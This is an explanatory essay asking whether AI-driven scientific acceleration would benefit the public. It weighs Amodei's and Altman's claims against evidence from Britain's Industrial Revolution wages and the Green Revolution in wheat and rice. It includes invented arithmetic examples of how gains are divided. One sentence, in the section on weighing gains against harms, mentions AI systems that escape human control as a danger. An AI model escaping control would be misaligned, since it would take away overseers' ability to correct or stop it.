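# Would faster scientific progress from AI benefit the public? Evidence from past technologies and the AI boom

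## The argument that faster science will benefit everyone

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or predicting the shape of a protein. The AI boom is the steep rise in investment in AI companies, the value of those companies and the number of people using their products since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. One of the most common arguments supporters give for continuing to develop AI is that it will speed up research and engineering, and that the results will reach ordinary households as the results of earlier inventions did.

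The best-known versions of the argument come from the heads of two leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Amodei describes a world in which AI has defeated most diseases in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), and Altman promises "shared prosperity" on a scale that people today can hardly picture in *The Intelligence Age* (2024). Both men stand to gain a great deal if the public believes them, and Amodei admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they list the benefits of their own product. Both have also conceded in print that the benefits might not spread.

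### The steps from discovery to benefit

The argument has four steps. AI speeds up discovery, discoveries become products, products become affordable, and the gain to the public outweighs what the public pays or risks to get it. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

Amodei has worked out the step about discovery in the most detail. He assumes "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Research would still be limited by the pace at which cells grow, the scarcity of good data and the complexity of living things. But he thinks biology's main shortage is of clever researchers. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that a small number of people make most of these discoveries,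 often the same people repeatedly. His favourite example is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Scientists had known about it as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing.

Amodei guesses from this that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, fitting 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, since experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The results he considers likely include the end of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He presents the tenfold figure as a judgement based on his time as a biologist. He has not become more cautious since. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, a blog post from November, quotes a clip in which Amodei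 expects cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness to be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

Altman makes the same claim in less detail. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he calls scientific progress "the biggest driver of overall progress" and says scientists have told him that AI has made them two or three times more productive. He does not explain which parts of research would speed up or what would limit them. In *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), an Axios reporter made the same complaint about his earlier essay, finding his answers "long on enthusiasm but short on specifics".

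Amodei has become more worried about how long it takes to turn discoveries into products. In 2024 he attributed much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small effect takes a huge study. He expected drugs that work very well to pass quickly, as the COVID vaccines did in nine months, and allowed about a year for a drug from start to finish. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expected AI to overwhelm the American and European approval systems unless regulators reform them. A drug candidate typically needs seven or eight years to get through either system. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and some control groups. At eight years, a drug that entered trials on the first day of the 5-to-10-year window in his forecast would reach patients near the end of it, and one that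 entered in the third year might miss it.

Amodei and Altman mean different things by affordability. Amodei expects competition to bring down the price of treatments in rich countries, as it did for mobile phones, and he expects voters there to demand access. For the poorest countries, he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could arrive within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, given a large effort by charities, governments and AI companies. Altman is mostly talking about the price of AI itself. In *Three Observations* (2025), he writes that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. Cheap AI lowers the cost of finding a drug, but it does not guarantee a low price for the drug, because the price depends on how many companies may sell it. A new drug under patent usually has one seller, while mobile phones had many.

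The last step is to weigh the gain against the harms, which include lost jobs, higher inequality and the dangers of the technology. Altman answers the concern about jobs with a historical example, writing in *The Intelligence Age* that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, make a similar appeal to the electric power lines that reached rural America from the 1920s, and they note that the benefits spread unevenly at first.

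In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei uses farming to illustrate how workers adapted to past technologies, but doubts that the pattern will repeat with AI. Better ploughs made each farm worker more productive, and wages rose. Economists call such a machine a *complement* to workers because it makes their labour more valuable. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over parts of the job, but the parts left to people became more valuable. Finally, combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything, becoming *substitutes* that replaced farm labour, and workers moved to factories. They could do so because there was other work that machines could not do. Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against this happening again, because an AI with the general abilities of a person could also do the new jobs.

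His 2024 essay describes what happens "if everything goes right", so it does not settle whether the gains outweigh the dangers. He discusses the dangers, such as biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control, in other essays. Readers have to weigh the gains against the dangers themselves, and neither man gives figures for the dangers.

### What Amodei and Altman concede

Neither man argues that discovery is enough. Amodei writes that he is "not as confident that AI can address inequality and economic growth" as he is that it can invent things. Average output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he would count it "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched places like the United States and did little for places like sub-Saharan Africa. Within rich countries he is fairly hopeful about access to new treatments, but he says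 inequality of wealth "seems harder". By 2026 he had gone further, warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", in which growth comes easily and the hard part is "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits". Fortune (2026) quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his own industry.

Altman first conceded, in *The Intelligence Age*, that if society builds too few chips and power plants, AI will be scarce, people will fight wars over it, and it will become "mostly a tool for rich people". His company wants to build data centres, so it would benefit if people accepted this argument. A few months later he made a broader concession in *Three Observations*, writing that technology tends to improve average health and income over the long run, but "increasing equality does not seem technologically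 determined", and the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) adds that governments may need "new economic models" if everyone is to take part. Both men have suggested taxes, payments or other ways of sharing the proceeds.

These concessions narrow the disagreement with critics. Whether everyone benefits depends on what happens to prices, pay, company shares and taxes after a discovery.

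### Four routes, with an invented example

People can benefit from a technical gain through cheaper or better products, higher wages, ownership of companies, and taxes that pay for public services or transfers. A hypothetical drug shows how the same gain can be divided among these four channels.

Suppose one million patients each buy a year's course of the drug for $1,000. The maker employs 20,000 workers at $50,000 each, has no other costs and earns no profit. An AI system then designs a machine that doubles each worker's output. Ignoring the cost of the machine, 10,000 workers can now make the million courses, and the cost of a course falls to $500, a total saving of $500 million a year.

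Who gets it depends on competition and law. Suppose the company holds a patent on the machine, cuts the price to $800, raises the pay of the remaining workers to $55,000, and pays a 20% tax on its profit. When the patent ends some years later, rivals copy the machine, and competition pushes the price down to the new cost of $550, which includes the higher pay.

| Route | Yearly gain under the patent | Yearly gain after rivals copy the machine |
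|---|---|---|
| Lower price for patients | $200 million | $450 million |
| Higher pay for the workers who stay | $50 million | $50 million |
| Profit kept by shareholders | $200 million | $0 |
| Tax on profit, for public spending | $50 million | $0 |

The patients' gain is called *consumer surplus*, which is what a product is worth to its buyers beyond what they pay for it. A patient who would have paid up to $1,200 had a surplus of $200 at the old price, has $400 under the patent, and has $650 once rivals arrive. Lower prices also bring in new buyers, whom the table leaves out. Someone who can pay at most $700 can't buy the drug at $800 but gets a surplus of $150 at $550. However, consumer surplus depends on what people can pay, not on how badly they need the drug. A patient with $100 to spend can't buy it at any of these prices and so has no surplus.

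The workers who stay gain in *real wage*, which is pay adjusted for changes in prices. Their pay has risen by 10%, so if the prices of the things they buy have risen by 4%, their real wage is up by about 6%. But under the patent, the share of the company's income that goes to wages has fallen from 100% to 69% ($550 million out of $800 million). The same can happen across a whole country, where pay can rise while the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, falls.

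Shareholders gain first. If investors value the company at ten times its yearly profit after tax, it is worth $2 billion as soon as they believe the machine will work, before any patient has paid less. This raises the shareholders' *wealth share*, the part of all household wealth that belongs to a group such as the richest 1%. Households without shares gain nothing this way.

Ten thousand workers have also lost their jobs. If they all find new ones at $30,000, they lose a combined $200 million a year. The country is still $300 million better off, because the saving is $500 million. But a dismissed worker who also takes the drug has gained $200 from the lower price and lost $20,000 in pay. These workers would have kept their jobs if the fall in price to $550 had doubled sales to two million courses, because the industry would then have needed all 20,000 workers.

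### Gains and gaps

Whether people end up better off than before is a separate question from whether they fall further behind others. If total income grew by half in a country of nine workers and one owner, for example, the workers could all earn more and still fall further behind the owner.

| | Before | Everyone gains | The workers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of each worker | $50,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 |
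| Income of the owner | $550,000 | $1,005,000 | $1,095,000 |
| Total income | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Owner's part of the total | 55% | 67% | 73% |

Average income rises from $100,000 to $150,000 in both outcomes, so a growth figure alone doesn't show which one occurred. When everyone gains, each worker is 10% better off, even though the gap between worker and owner has grown from $500,000 to $950,000. In the other outcome, nine out of ten people are poorer even though average income has risen by half. A yearly tax of $90,000 on the owner, shared equally among the workers, would turn the worse outcome into the better one, and the owner would still have almost twice the original income.

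Someone who cares only about absolute gains can be content when everyone gains, but only up to a point, because some things do not become more plentiful as a country gets richer. Altman himself expects the price of land to rise, perhaps dramatically, while many other goods get cheaper. If the owner's new money pushes up the worker's rent by $6,000 a year, the worker ends up worse off despite the extra $5,000. Amodei also fears that a few very rich people could steer government if the economy no longer needed ordinary people, since democracy rests partly on that need.

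This arithmetic doesn't show which outcome AI will bring. Earlier technologies are better evidence, since most are old enough for us to see who gained. We can ask the same questions about a cotton mill, a new variety of wheat or a chatbot: who gained, by which of the four routes, after how long, who missed out, and what changed that. The length of the wait matters because a gain that takes sixty years comes too late for the workers who were harmed. What ended the wait also matters, because prices sometimes fall without public pressure when a patent runs out, and sometimes fall because people campaign, bargain or pass a law.

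## British factories and workers' wages, 1780–1850

Britain was the first country to move a large part of its manufacturing into factories, mostly between the 1760s and the 1840s. Cotton changed fastest. In the early 1700s a hand spinner needed more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn. By about 1795, a spinner using a power-assisted machine called a mule needed about 300 hours. Cotton grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% thirty years later, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), a history of cotton workers by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson.

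Wages eventually rose a great deal, but for several decades most workers could buy little more than before. Economists call this period *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 accused factory owners of growing rich on the misery of their workers.

### Allen's estimate

The economic historian Robert Allen coined the phrase "Engels' pause" for the period when wages lagged behind output. In his 2009 paper of that name, he calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

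Allen measured pay by dividing an index of manual workers' earnings by Charles Feinstein, another economic historian, by the cost of living. He then raised the result by 14% to cover salaried and self-employed people, who earned more. For output he used estimates by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, which exist only for a few years between 1760 and 1860, and estimated the missing years himself. Nobody at the time recorded the country's total profits, so he calculated them by subtracting total wages and rents from national output. Total wages were the average wage times the number of workers, and total rents were the average rent times the area of farmland. He then divided profits by the value of the country's buildings, machines and other capital to get the profit rate.

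The profit rate rose from about 10% a year in the late 1700s to more than 20% by the mid-1800s. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half. The share going to owners of capital rose from 20% to over 40%, partly because landowners' share also shrank.

If Allen's wage figures are too low, his profits are too high by the same amount. Company records partly support his profit figures. Cotton firms earned 9 to 13% on their capital around 1800, after allowing for wear and tear. Woollen firms earned 12 to 16% in the 1850s, and since about half of their capital was credit to customers, Allen estimates their buildings and machines earned more than 20%.

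### How the choice of prices changes the answer

Real wages depend on prices as much as on pay, and historians have disagreed about both. The 12% figure comes from Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), which used his own cost-of-living index. Gregory Clark, the best-known optimist about wages in this period, used building workers' wages in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005). A later version of his series shows real wages rising by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840.

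Allen's *Pessimism Preserved* (2007) combined the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's price indexes. The combined index was much closer to Feinstein's, and it raises the growth in real wages only from 12% to 18%. Allen also disputes Clark's claim that workers gained more than owners, which depends on output having grown slowly. Clark estimates that output per person rose 29% between 1760 and 1860, while Crafts estimates 73%. Clark's figure for national income in 1801 relies on rents for newly let property, which were higher than average rents because prices were rising. His estimates also imply that productivity grew only in textiles, although other historians have found growth in iron, canals, shipping and farming.

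Day wages are also hard to convert into yearly income, because nobody knows how many days a year people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) avoided this problem in *Unreal wages* by using the pay of workers hired by the year, and their series rises by 35% between 1780 and 1840. But yearly income can also rise because people work more days, and Humphries and Weisdorf attribute much of the growth to such an "Industrious Revolution". A family that earns more by giving up days off has gained less than the increase in its income suggests.

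Workers also bought less beer and coarse wool and more tea, sugar and printed cotton, so the cost of a fixed list of goods became a worse guide to the cost of living. Horrell (2023), in *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869*, built family budgets for eight dates and let the list of goods change between them. Her index stays close to the older ones until the late 1700s and then diverges. She finds that a fixed list exaggerates price rises in times of inflation, so it probably makes real wages during the Napoleonic Wars look lower than they were.

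Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, corrected Allen's figure for growth in output per worker. Allen's own method should have given a 39% rise, and newer data give 38%. Crafts also showed how much measured real wage growth depends on the choice of prices, by dividing Feinstein's pay figures by the prices of everything Britain produced. Feinstein and Allen had used the prices of what workers bought.

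| Measure | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's pay and prices | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's pay and Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |
| Feinstein's pay, divided by the prices of what Britain produced | 44% |

The same pay therefore rose by 12%, 18% or 44%. The 44% figure is so much higher because factories made cotton cloth much cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on other things. It is the right figure for measuring how employers and workers divided the income from what they produced, and Crafts uses it to find that the labour share hardly changed, from 57% in 1780 to 59% in 1840. Profits rose as a share of national income over the period, but most of that gain came from landowners' rents, which fell from 22% in 1770 to under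 9% in 1860. Crafts describes this as a transfer from the old rich to the new rich.

Crafts probably has the stronger case about income shares. Allen's figure of 44% for labour in 1860 is far below the other estimates for the period, which lie between 55% and 65%. Allen himself later used tables of income by social class to estimate labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

Living standards should be measured using the prices workers paid, and Crafts agrees that wages lagged on this measure. On his figures, a worker in 1830 could buy only 14% more than in 1770, while output per worker had risen by 25%. By 1850 the gap had nearly closed, with wages up 49% and output per worker up 54% since 1770. Some of the missing gain went to foreign customers as cheaper cloth, while the British workers who made it still had to buy bread. Cotton goods made up 42% of British exports by 1814–1816, and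 the price of British exports fell by 44% relative to the price of imports between 1801 and 1840.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, calls the usual story "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong" in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. The size of the gap is contested. But even Clark's series shows little rise in wages until well into the 1810s, as Acemoglu and Johnson point out, and the Feinstein and Allen series show little until the mid or late 1820s.

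### Spinners and weavers

National averages hide what happened to the people whose work the machines took over. Hand spinners lost their trade first. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but the protests did not last, because cheap yarn greatly increased demand for weavers. Many former spinners took up weaving, which was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could be done at home. Hand-loom weavers' pay rose from about 6 shillings a week in 1770 to 23 shillings in 1805. In the terms of the invented drug factory, the spinning machine was a substitute for spinners and a complement to weavers.

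Then machines reached weaving, and by 1830 hand-loom weavers were back to about 6 shillings a week, although prices were higher than in 1770. Acemoglu and Johnson cite a parliamentary committee of 1835, which calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly pay could buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825. The number of hand-loom weavers fell from about 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

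Weavers' pay had been falling for years by 1813, when Britain had just 2,400 power looms. The early ones were hardly faster than hand looms. Newcomers had crowded into the trade, which grew from 108,000 weavers in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. Competition among them probably began the fall in pay, and the power loom made it permanent. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

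Many weavers stayed for decades in a trade that no longer paid enough to live on. Before the 1820s, cotton factories didn't grow fast enough to employ them, and factory owners often preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Factory work also meant giving up control over one's own hours. Weavers who moved gained little at first, because cotton factory workers' real pay fell by about 10% between 1806 and 1820 and then barely rose until about 1850. Cotton was the country's most inventive industry, yet average real pay across all cotton workers halved between 1806 and 1820.

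Wage figures also leave out living conditions in the new towns. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of the city 33 toilets served 7,095 people, or about 215 people per toilet. Cholera, typhoid and tuberculosis spread, and death rates in the textile towns rose from the 1820s. Workers who moved to Manchester for better pay faced a greater risk of early death, which adjusting wages for prices does not take into account.

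In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying that he had been wrong. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) attributes the change to what he saw happening to weavers. That is plausible, since he sat in Parliament and on a committee about poverty, but nobody has found a statement by Ricardo that confirms it.

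### Why wages eventually rose

Allen's explanation starts with a shortage of capital. New machines could make workers more productive, but somebody had to pay for them, and every new job in a town also required housing and streets. Firms couldn't easily replace equipment with extra workers. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is how much firms change the amount of capital per worker when wages change relative to the cost of capital. Allen estimates it at about 0.2 for 1810, so a 10% rise in the relative cost of labour would have led firms to use only about 2% more capital per worker.

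When invention sped up after 1800, the demand for capital therefore grew faster than the supply, and the return on capital went up. Workers' household budgets show that they saved almost nothing, so the money for investment had to come from owners. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6% of their profits and landowners 13.8% of their rents, which gives

investment as a share of national income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share.

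With Allen's shares for 1780 (23.3% profits, 21.4% rents), the formula gives 7.5%. With his shares for 1840 (38.5% and 12.5%), it gives 9.3%. In this account, higher profits paid for more machines and buildings, and by about 1850 there was enough capital to match the new technology. From then on wages grew along with output, and inequality stopped rising.

Allen tested the idea with a model of the whole economy. He fitted it only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the pause between those years. When he removed population growth, the pause disappeared, because owners no longer had to equip a growing workforce. When he held technical progress to its slow pre-industrial pace, neither growth nor inequality increased.

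Allen's explanation depends on profits having grown at the expense of wages, which Crafts disputes. With Crafts's figures for the shares of income going to profits and wages, the same formula gives an increase in investment from only 7.2% in 1780 to 7.3% in 1840. This doesn't refute Allen, because the saving rates would have to be estimated again from those shares, but it makes his account of where the money came from much less secure.

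Acemoglu and Johnson give a different answer in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). Employers hire based on what one more worker would add. Suppose ten people can mind all the machines in a mill. Output per worker is high, but an eleventh person would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to pay more. In their view, wages rise when technology creates new tasks that need people and when workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. Britain had little of either before the 1830s. Railways and heavy industry then created work in repair, design and offices, and workers gained the vote and stronger unions.

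The timing fits the first half of their explanation better than the second. Real wages grew by 30% between 1830 and 1850 on Crafts's figures. New kinds of work were already spreading by then. The share of families in the lower middle class, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. But political power came too late to have started the rise in wages, because most working men still couldn't vote. Parliament extended the vote to many working men in towns only in 1867, and gave unions secure legal recognition only in 1871.

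Between 1860 and 1900 real wages grew by 1.61% a year, while output per worker grew by only 1.03%. Unions and the vote could explain why wages grew faster, but so could cheap American grain and the emigration of millions of workers. Allen thinks grain and emigration helped but weren't decisive, since his model still works fairly well after 1860 without them.

Laws made a clearer difference to working conditions. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, and an 1847 law limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. In 1846, Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive. Workers' purchasing power rose about 17% in the 1840s, the largest rise of any decade between 1770 and 1860 in Crafts's figures. Cheaper food is one likely reason, though railway building was also booming in those years.

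### The length of the wait

The British case supports the claim that gains reach workers eventually, and there is a good argument that even the slow decades were better than the alternative. Britain's population grew about three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as in the previous seventy years. Crafts estimates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about 25%. Instead they rose by 12%, which he calls "a good outcome" in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021). The estimate assumes that the old link between population and wages would have continued, which nobody can check, but Allen's model also attributes much of the pause in wage growth to population growth.

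That argument concerns the average worker, but the gains came too late to matter to someone who took up weaving at twenty in 1805, when the pay was at its peak. That weaver was forty-five when the pay had fallen by nearly three quarters, and sixty-five by the time the average worker's purchasing power had almost caught up with output.

The recovery of British wages after 1830 also depended on machines needing people. In Allen's model, building more machines raised wages because each one needed workers to run it, and in Acemoglu and Johnson's account, the railways created jobs that only people could do. Ricardo wrote in a letter of June 1821 that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour. Amodei fears that AI could come close to doing all that work, and if he is right, the British recovery is weak evidence that wages would recover again.

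## High-yielding wheat and rice in poor countries, 1960–2010

The Green Revolution was the spread of new, higher-yielding crop varieties through Asia and Latin America from the mid-1960s, starting with wheat and rice. William Gaud, head of the US government's aid agency, coined the name in 1968 to contrast it with a communist "Red Revolution".

British workers waited decades for their pay to catch up with output, but the new seeds spread much faster. India and Pakistan released their first varieties of the new wheat in 1965, and by 1978 farmers in South Asia were growing such varieties on about two-thirds of their wheat land, according to *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021). Farmers in Africa waited far longer for the new seeds.

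### Shorter plants

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall and tend to fall over when farmers give them a lot of fertiliser. Breeders solved this by crossing them with dwarf plants. A short, stiff stem can hold up a heavy head of grain, and the plant puts more of its energy into grain and less into stalk and leaves.

The wheat came from a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, set up in Mexico in 1943. Led by the plant scientist Norman Borlaug, the programme first bred wheat that resisted leaf rust, a disease that cuts yields, and began using dwarf plants in 1953. Borlaug took dwarf wheat seeds to India in 1963.

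The rice came from the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), which opened in the Philippines in 1960. *Changing the world with seeds*, a history in IRRI's own magazine, Rice Today, reports that the breeder Peter Jennings and his team crossed a dwarf variety from Taiwan with a tall one from Indonesia in 1962. A year later Jennings discovered that a single gene made the offspring short. The cross, the eighth of only 38, produced IR8, a plant about 120 centimetres tall that stayed upright under heavy fertiliser. It also grew well whatever the length of the day, so farmers could plant it at many latitudes and in any season. IRRI released IR8 in November 1966.

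The new programmes made fast progress largely because scientists in Japan, North America and Europe had been improving wheat, rice and maize for decades. This gave them good plants to start from and a good knowledge of the crops' genetics. Nobody had done the same for cassava, millet or sorghum, on which many Africans depended.

### Who paid, and why the seeds were free

Private companies had little reason to develop high-yielding wheat and rice. Farmers who bought the seed could replant part of the harvest or sell some to neighbours, so companies would soon lose their customers. A single government also had little reason to pay for the research, because other countries would get most of the benefit. *Green Revolution* (Pingali 2012) uses these two points to explain why the work needed international funding.

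Companies did breed hybrid maize, sorghum and millet. Seed saved from a hybrid gives a poorer crop, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. But these hybrids made up less than 5% of the roughly 8,000 new varieties that *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001) counted in developing countries between 1965 and 1998.

Charities and governments paid for most of the rest. The Ford and Rockefeller Foundations and several national aid agencies funded IRRI and its sister centre for wheat and maize in Mexico. In 1971 the donors formed a group, now called CGIAR, to support a growing network of such centres. Their motives were partly humanitarian and partly political, because the United States feared that rural poverty would lead to revolutions in Asia and Latin America.

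The international centres made their seeds and breeding material freely available, and farmers passed the seeds on to one another. Copying therefore began at once, whereas a patented medicine usually can't be copied until the patent ends. National breeders also crossed the centres' plants with their own. About 36% of the new varieties came from crosses made at the centres, and another 22% were crossed by national breeders but had an ancestor from one of the centres.

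Local breeding made dwarf rice suitable for much more of India's rice land. Evenson and Gollin report that the first dwarf rices would have suited only about 35% of that land. Later versions, with resistance to local pests and diseases, raised the figure to more than 80%.

### What a ten-year delay would have cost

Countries that adopted the new seeds differed from the others in many ways, so a simple comparison of their incomes would overstate the seeds' effect. Gollin and colleagues avoided this by using the dates on which the centres first released new varieties of each crop: wheat in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, cassava in 1984 and yams in 1990. These dates depended on progress in the centres' research and had little to do with how well any one country was doing.

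They first compared the yields of 16 crops with each other and with those of nine minor crops, such as quinoa and taro, that nobody had made much effort to improve. Yields of the two groups followed the same trend before the new varieties came out. Ten years after a release, the improved crop's yield was 9% higher than it would otherwise have been, and after forty years, 75% higher. Yields rose gradually because farmers took time to adopt the seeds and breeders kept improving them.

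Next they worked out how much each country stood to gain from the crops it already grew in the early 1960s:

yield relative to a world without the new seeds = sum over all crops of (the crop's share of food production in 1961–1964 × the crop's yield relative to a world without the new seeds).

After the release of high-yielding varieties, cereal yields rose by about 1.3% a year and root crop yields by about 0.9%. At those rates, a country that grew only rice would have gained about 77% by 2010, and one that grew only cassava about 26%. The average gain across 90 developing countries was 44%.

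Gollin and colleagues also tested whether countries that stood to gain more from the seeds became richer. The economies of countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize grew at about the same pace as others before 1965, and began to pull ahead about ten years later. Gollin and colleagues estimate that if the Green Revolution had started ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17%, or $1,273, lower in 2010. In the least developed countries, where incomes were much lower, the loss would have been $392 per person, or 19%. The total loss up to 2010 would have been about $83 trillion, or roughly one year of world output. By comparison, CGIAR would have spent about $16 billion if it had spent its 1998 budget of $349 million every year from 1965 to 2010, although national breeding programmes together spent several times more.

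Incomes rose by more than the extra grain was worth because fewer people had to farm, and many moved to more productive work. Families also had fewer children, which left more working adults for each dependant. The higher share of working adults accounts for about a fifth of the income gain.

The estimate could still be too high. Some rice-growing countries in East Asia built successful export industries after 1965 for reasons that may have had little to do with rice, and similar growth before 1965 doesn't rule this out. Gollin and colleagues also calculate that income would have been 51% lower if the Green Revolution had never happened, but they consider that scenario implausible because other breeders would probably have made the same advances later. Evenson and Gollin think national programmes alone could have achieved 50 to 60% of the gains.

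Even half the estimated cost of a ten-year delay would be very large. This is some of the best evidence that faster science greatly benefits poor people, at least when the results spread as freely as these seeds did.

### Cheaper food and higher farm incomes

People who bought their food gained through lower prices. Evenson and Gollin used a model of world farming to estimate that if breeders had made no progress in developing countries after 1965, food prices in 1999 would have been 35 to 66% higher and 32 to 42 million more young children would have been malnourished. In the model, farmers in rich countries grow and export more to fill part of the gap, which limits the rise in prices. The poor gained most relative to their income, because they spend a larger share of it on food.

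Economists disagree widely about how much the seeds lowered crop prices. Baldos, Cisneros-Pineda and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions*, used a newer and more detailed model and found that the seeds had lowered world crop prices by only 1.72% by 2015. In that model, farmers without the seeds would have made up most of the lost harvest in other ways, without much higher prices. If that is right, buyers gained much less than Evenson and Gollin thought.

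Household evidence depends less on such models. In Bangladesh, the price of rice fell steadily between 1992 and 2000. Families ate the same amount of rice, spent the savings on other foods, and had better-nourished children, according to research that Pingali reviews. A ten-year study in southern India found that higher rice production explained about a third of the large rise in calories and protein consumed by farmers and landless workers.

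Results for farmers were more mixed, because cheaper food meant lower prices for their crops. In *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* (2003), Evenson and Gollin conclude that farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than prices did. Suppose a farmer spends $200 on a hectare, harvests two tonnes and sells them at $150 a tonne, for a profit of $100. New seed and fertiliser raise the cost per hectare to $300 and the harvest to four tonnes. If larger harvests everywhere push the price down to $120 a tonne, the farmer makes $180. A neighbour who has no irrigation and still harvests two tonnes now makes only $40.

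Some people who couldn't use the seeds gained through higher wages instead. Workers moved from dry areas to irrigated ones, where there was more to harvest, and studies of several Asian countries found that this migration evened out wages between the two areas. In India, a 1% rise in farm output per hectare reduced poverty by about 0.4% in the short run and 1.9% in the long run, as food became cheaper and wages rose.

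### Dry regions, small farmers and Africa

The new plants needed water. High-yielding wheat raised harvests by about 40% on irrigated land but often by no more than 10% on dry land, according to Pingali. By the mid-1980s, farmers had adopted the new wheat and rice on nearly all irrigated land but on very little land with scarce rain. The poorest parts of South Asia relied on rain, so the gap between regions widened.

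Many small farmers also lacked credit, secure rights to their land or a reliable supply of fertiliser. Governments sometimes subsidised machines, which favoured large farms. Women farmers gained less than men because the people promoting the seeds dealt mostly with men. Women farmed as efficiently as men when they had the same land and equipment.

Sub-Saharan Africa missed most of the early gains. By 1998, farmers had planted new varieties on 82% of the cropland in Asia and 27% in Africa. Breeding added about 1% a year to Asia's farm output in the 1970s and 1980s, and about a quarter as much to Africa's.

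Some of the causes were outside the breeders' control. Much of Africa had plenty of land, so farmers had little reason to farm each hectare more intensively, and poor roads and markets made fertiliser expensive. But Evenson and Gollin mostly blame the research. In the 1960s and 1970s, breeders tried to save time by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America, but these varieties did badly in African conditions. Suitable varieties arrived only in the 1980s, when researchers began to breed for African crops and climates.

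The United States had seen the same problem on a smaller scale. Farmers in Alabama got useful hybrid maize about 20 years after farmers in Iowa, because nobody had yet bred hybrids that suited Alabama. Meanwhile, better harvests in other states pushed down the prices Alabama's farmers received.

New varieties covered about 25% of Africa's food-crop area in the late 1990s and 43% by 2010, according to *Nutrient adequacy for poor households in Africa would improve with higher income*. But Ariga, Mabaya and colleagues (2019), in *Can improved agricultural technologies spur a green revolution in Africa?*, found that small farmers in most African countries still struggled to get affordable seed and fertiliser.

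### Pollution and spared land

In *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (The India Forum, 2023), Glenn Davis Stone, a professor of environmental science, rejects the usual account of India's Green Revolution. He argues that wheat boomed after 1967 mainly because the government paid more for it, and that farmers grew less of other crops as a result. Total grain production grew no faster than before the drought of 1965–1967. The fertiliser needed to grow a tonne of food rose from 8 kilograms in 1965 to 44 in 1980, and India had to import much of it.

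Stone is probably right that prices explain part of the wheat boom. But Indian price policy can't explain why the yields of one crop after another rose across dozens of countries once breeders had released new varieties. Steady growth in total grain production also doesn't prove that the seeds added nothing, since growth might have slowed without them as good new land ran out.

It is harder to dispute that fertiliser and pesticides have contaminated water and soil in Punjab, the Indian state at the centre of the Green Revolution. *Expected increase in staple crop imports in water-scarce countries in 2050* describes how irrigation has also depleted the groundwater in many districts of Punjab and neighbouring Haryana. Diets worsened in some places too, because wheat and rice displaced beans and vegetables that had supplied iron and vitamins.

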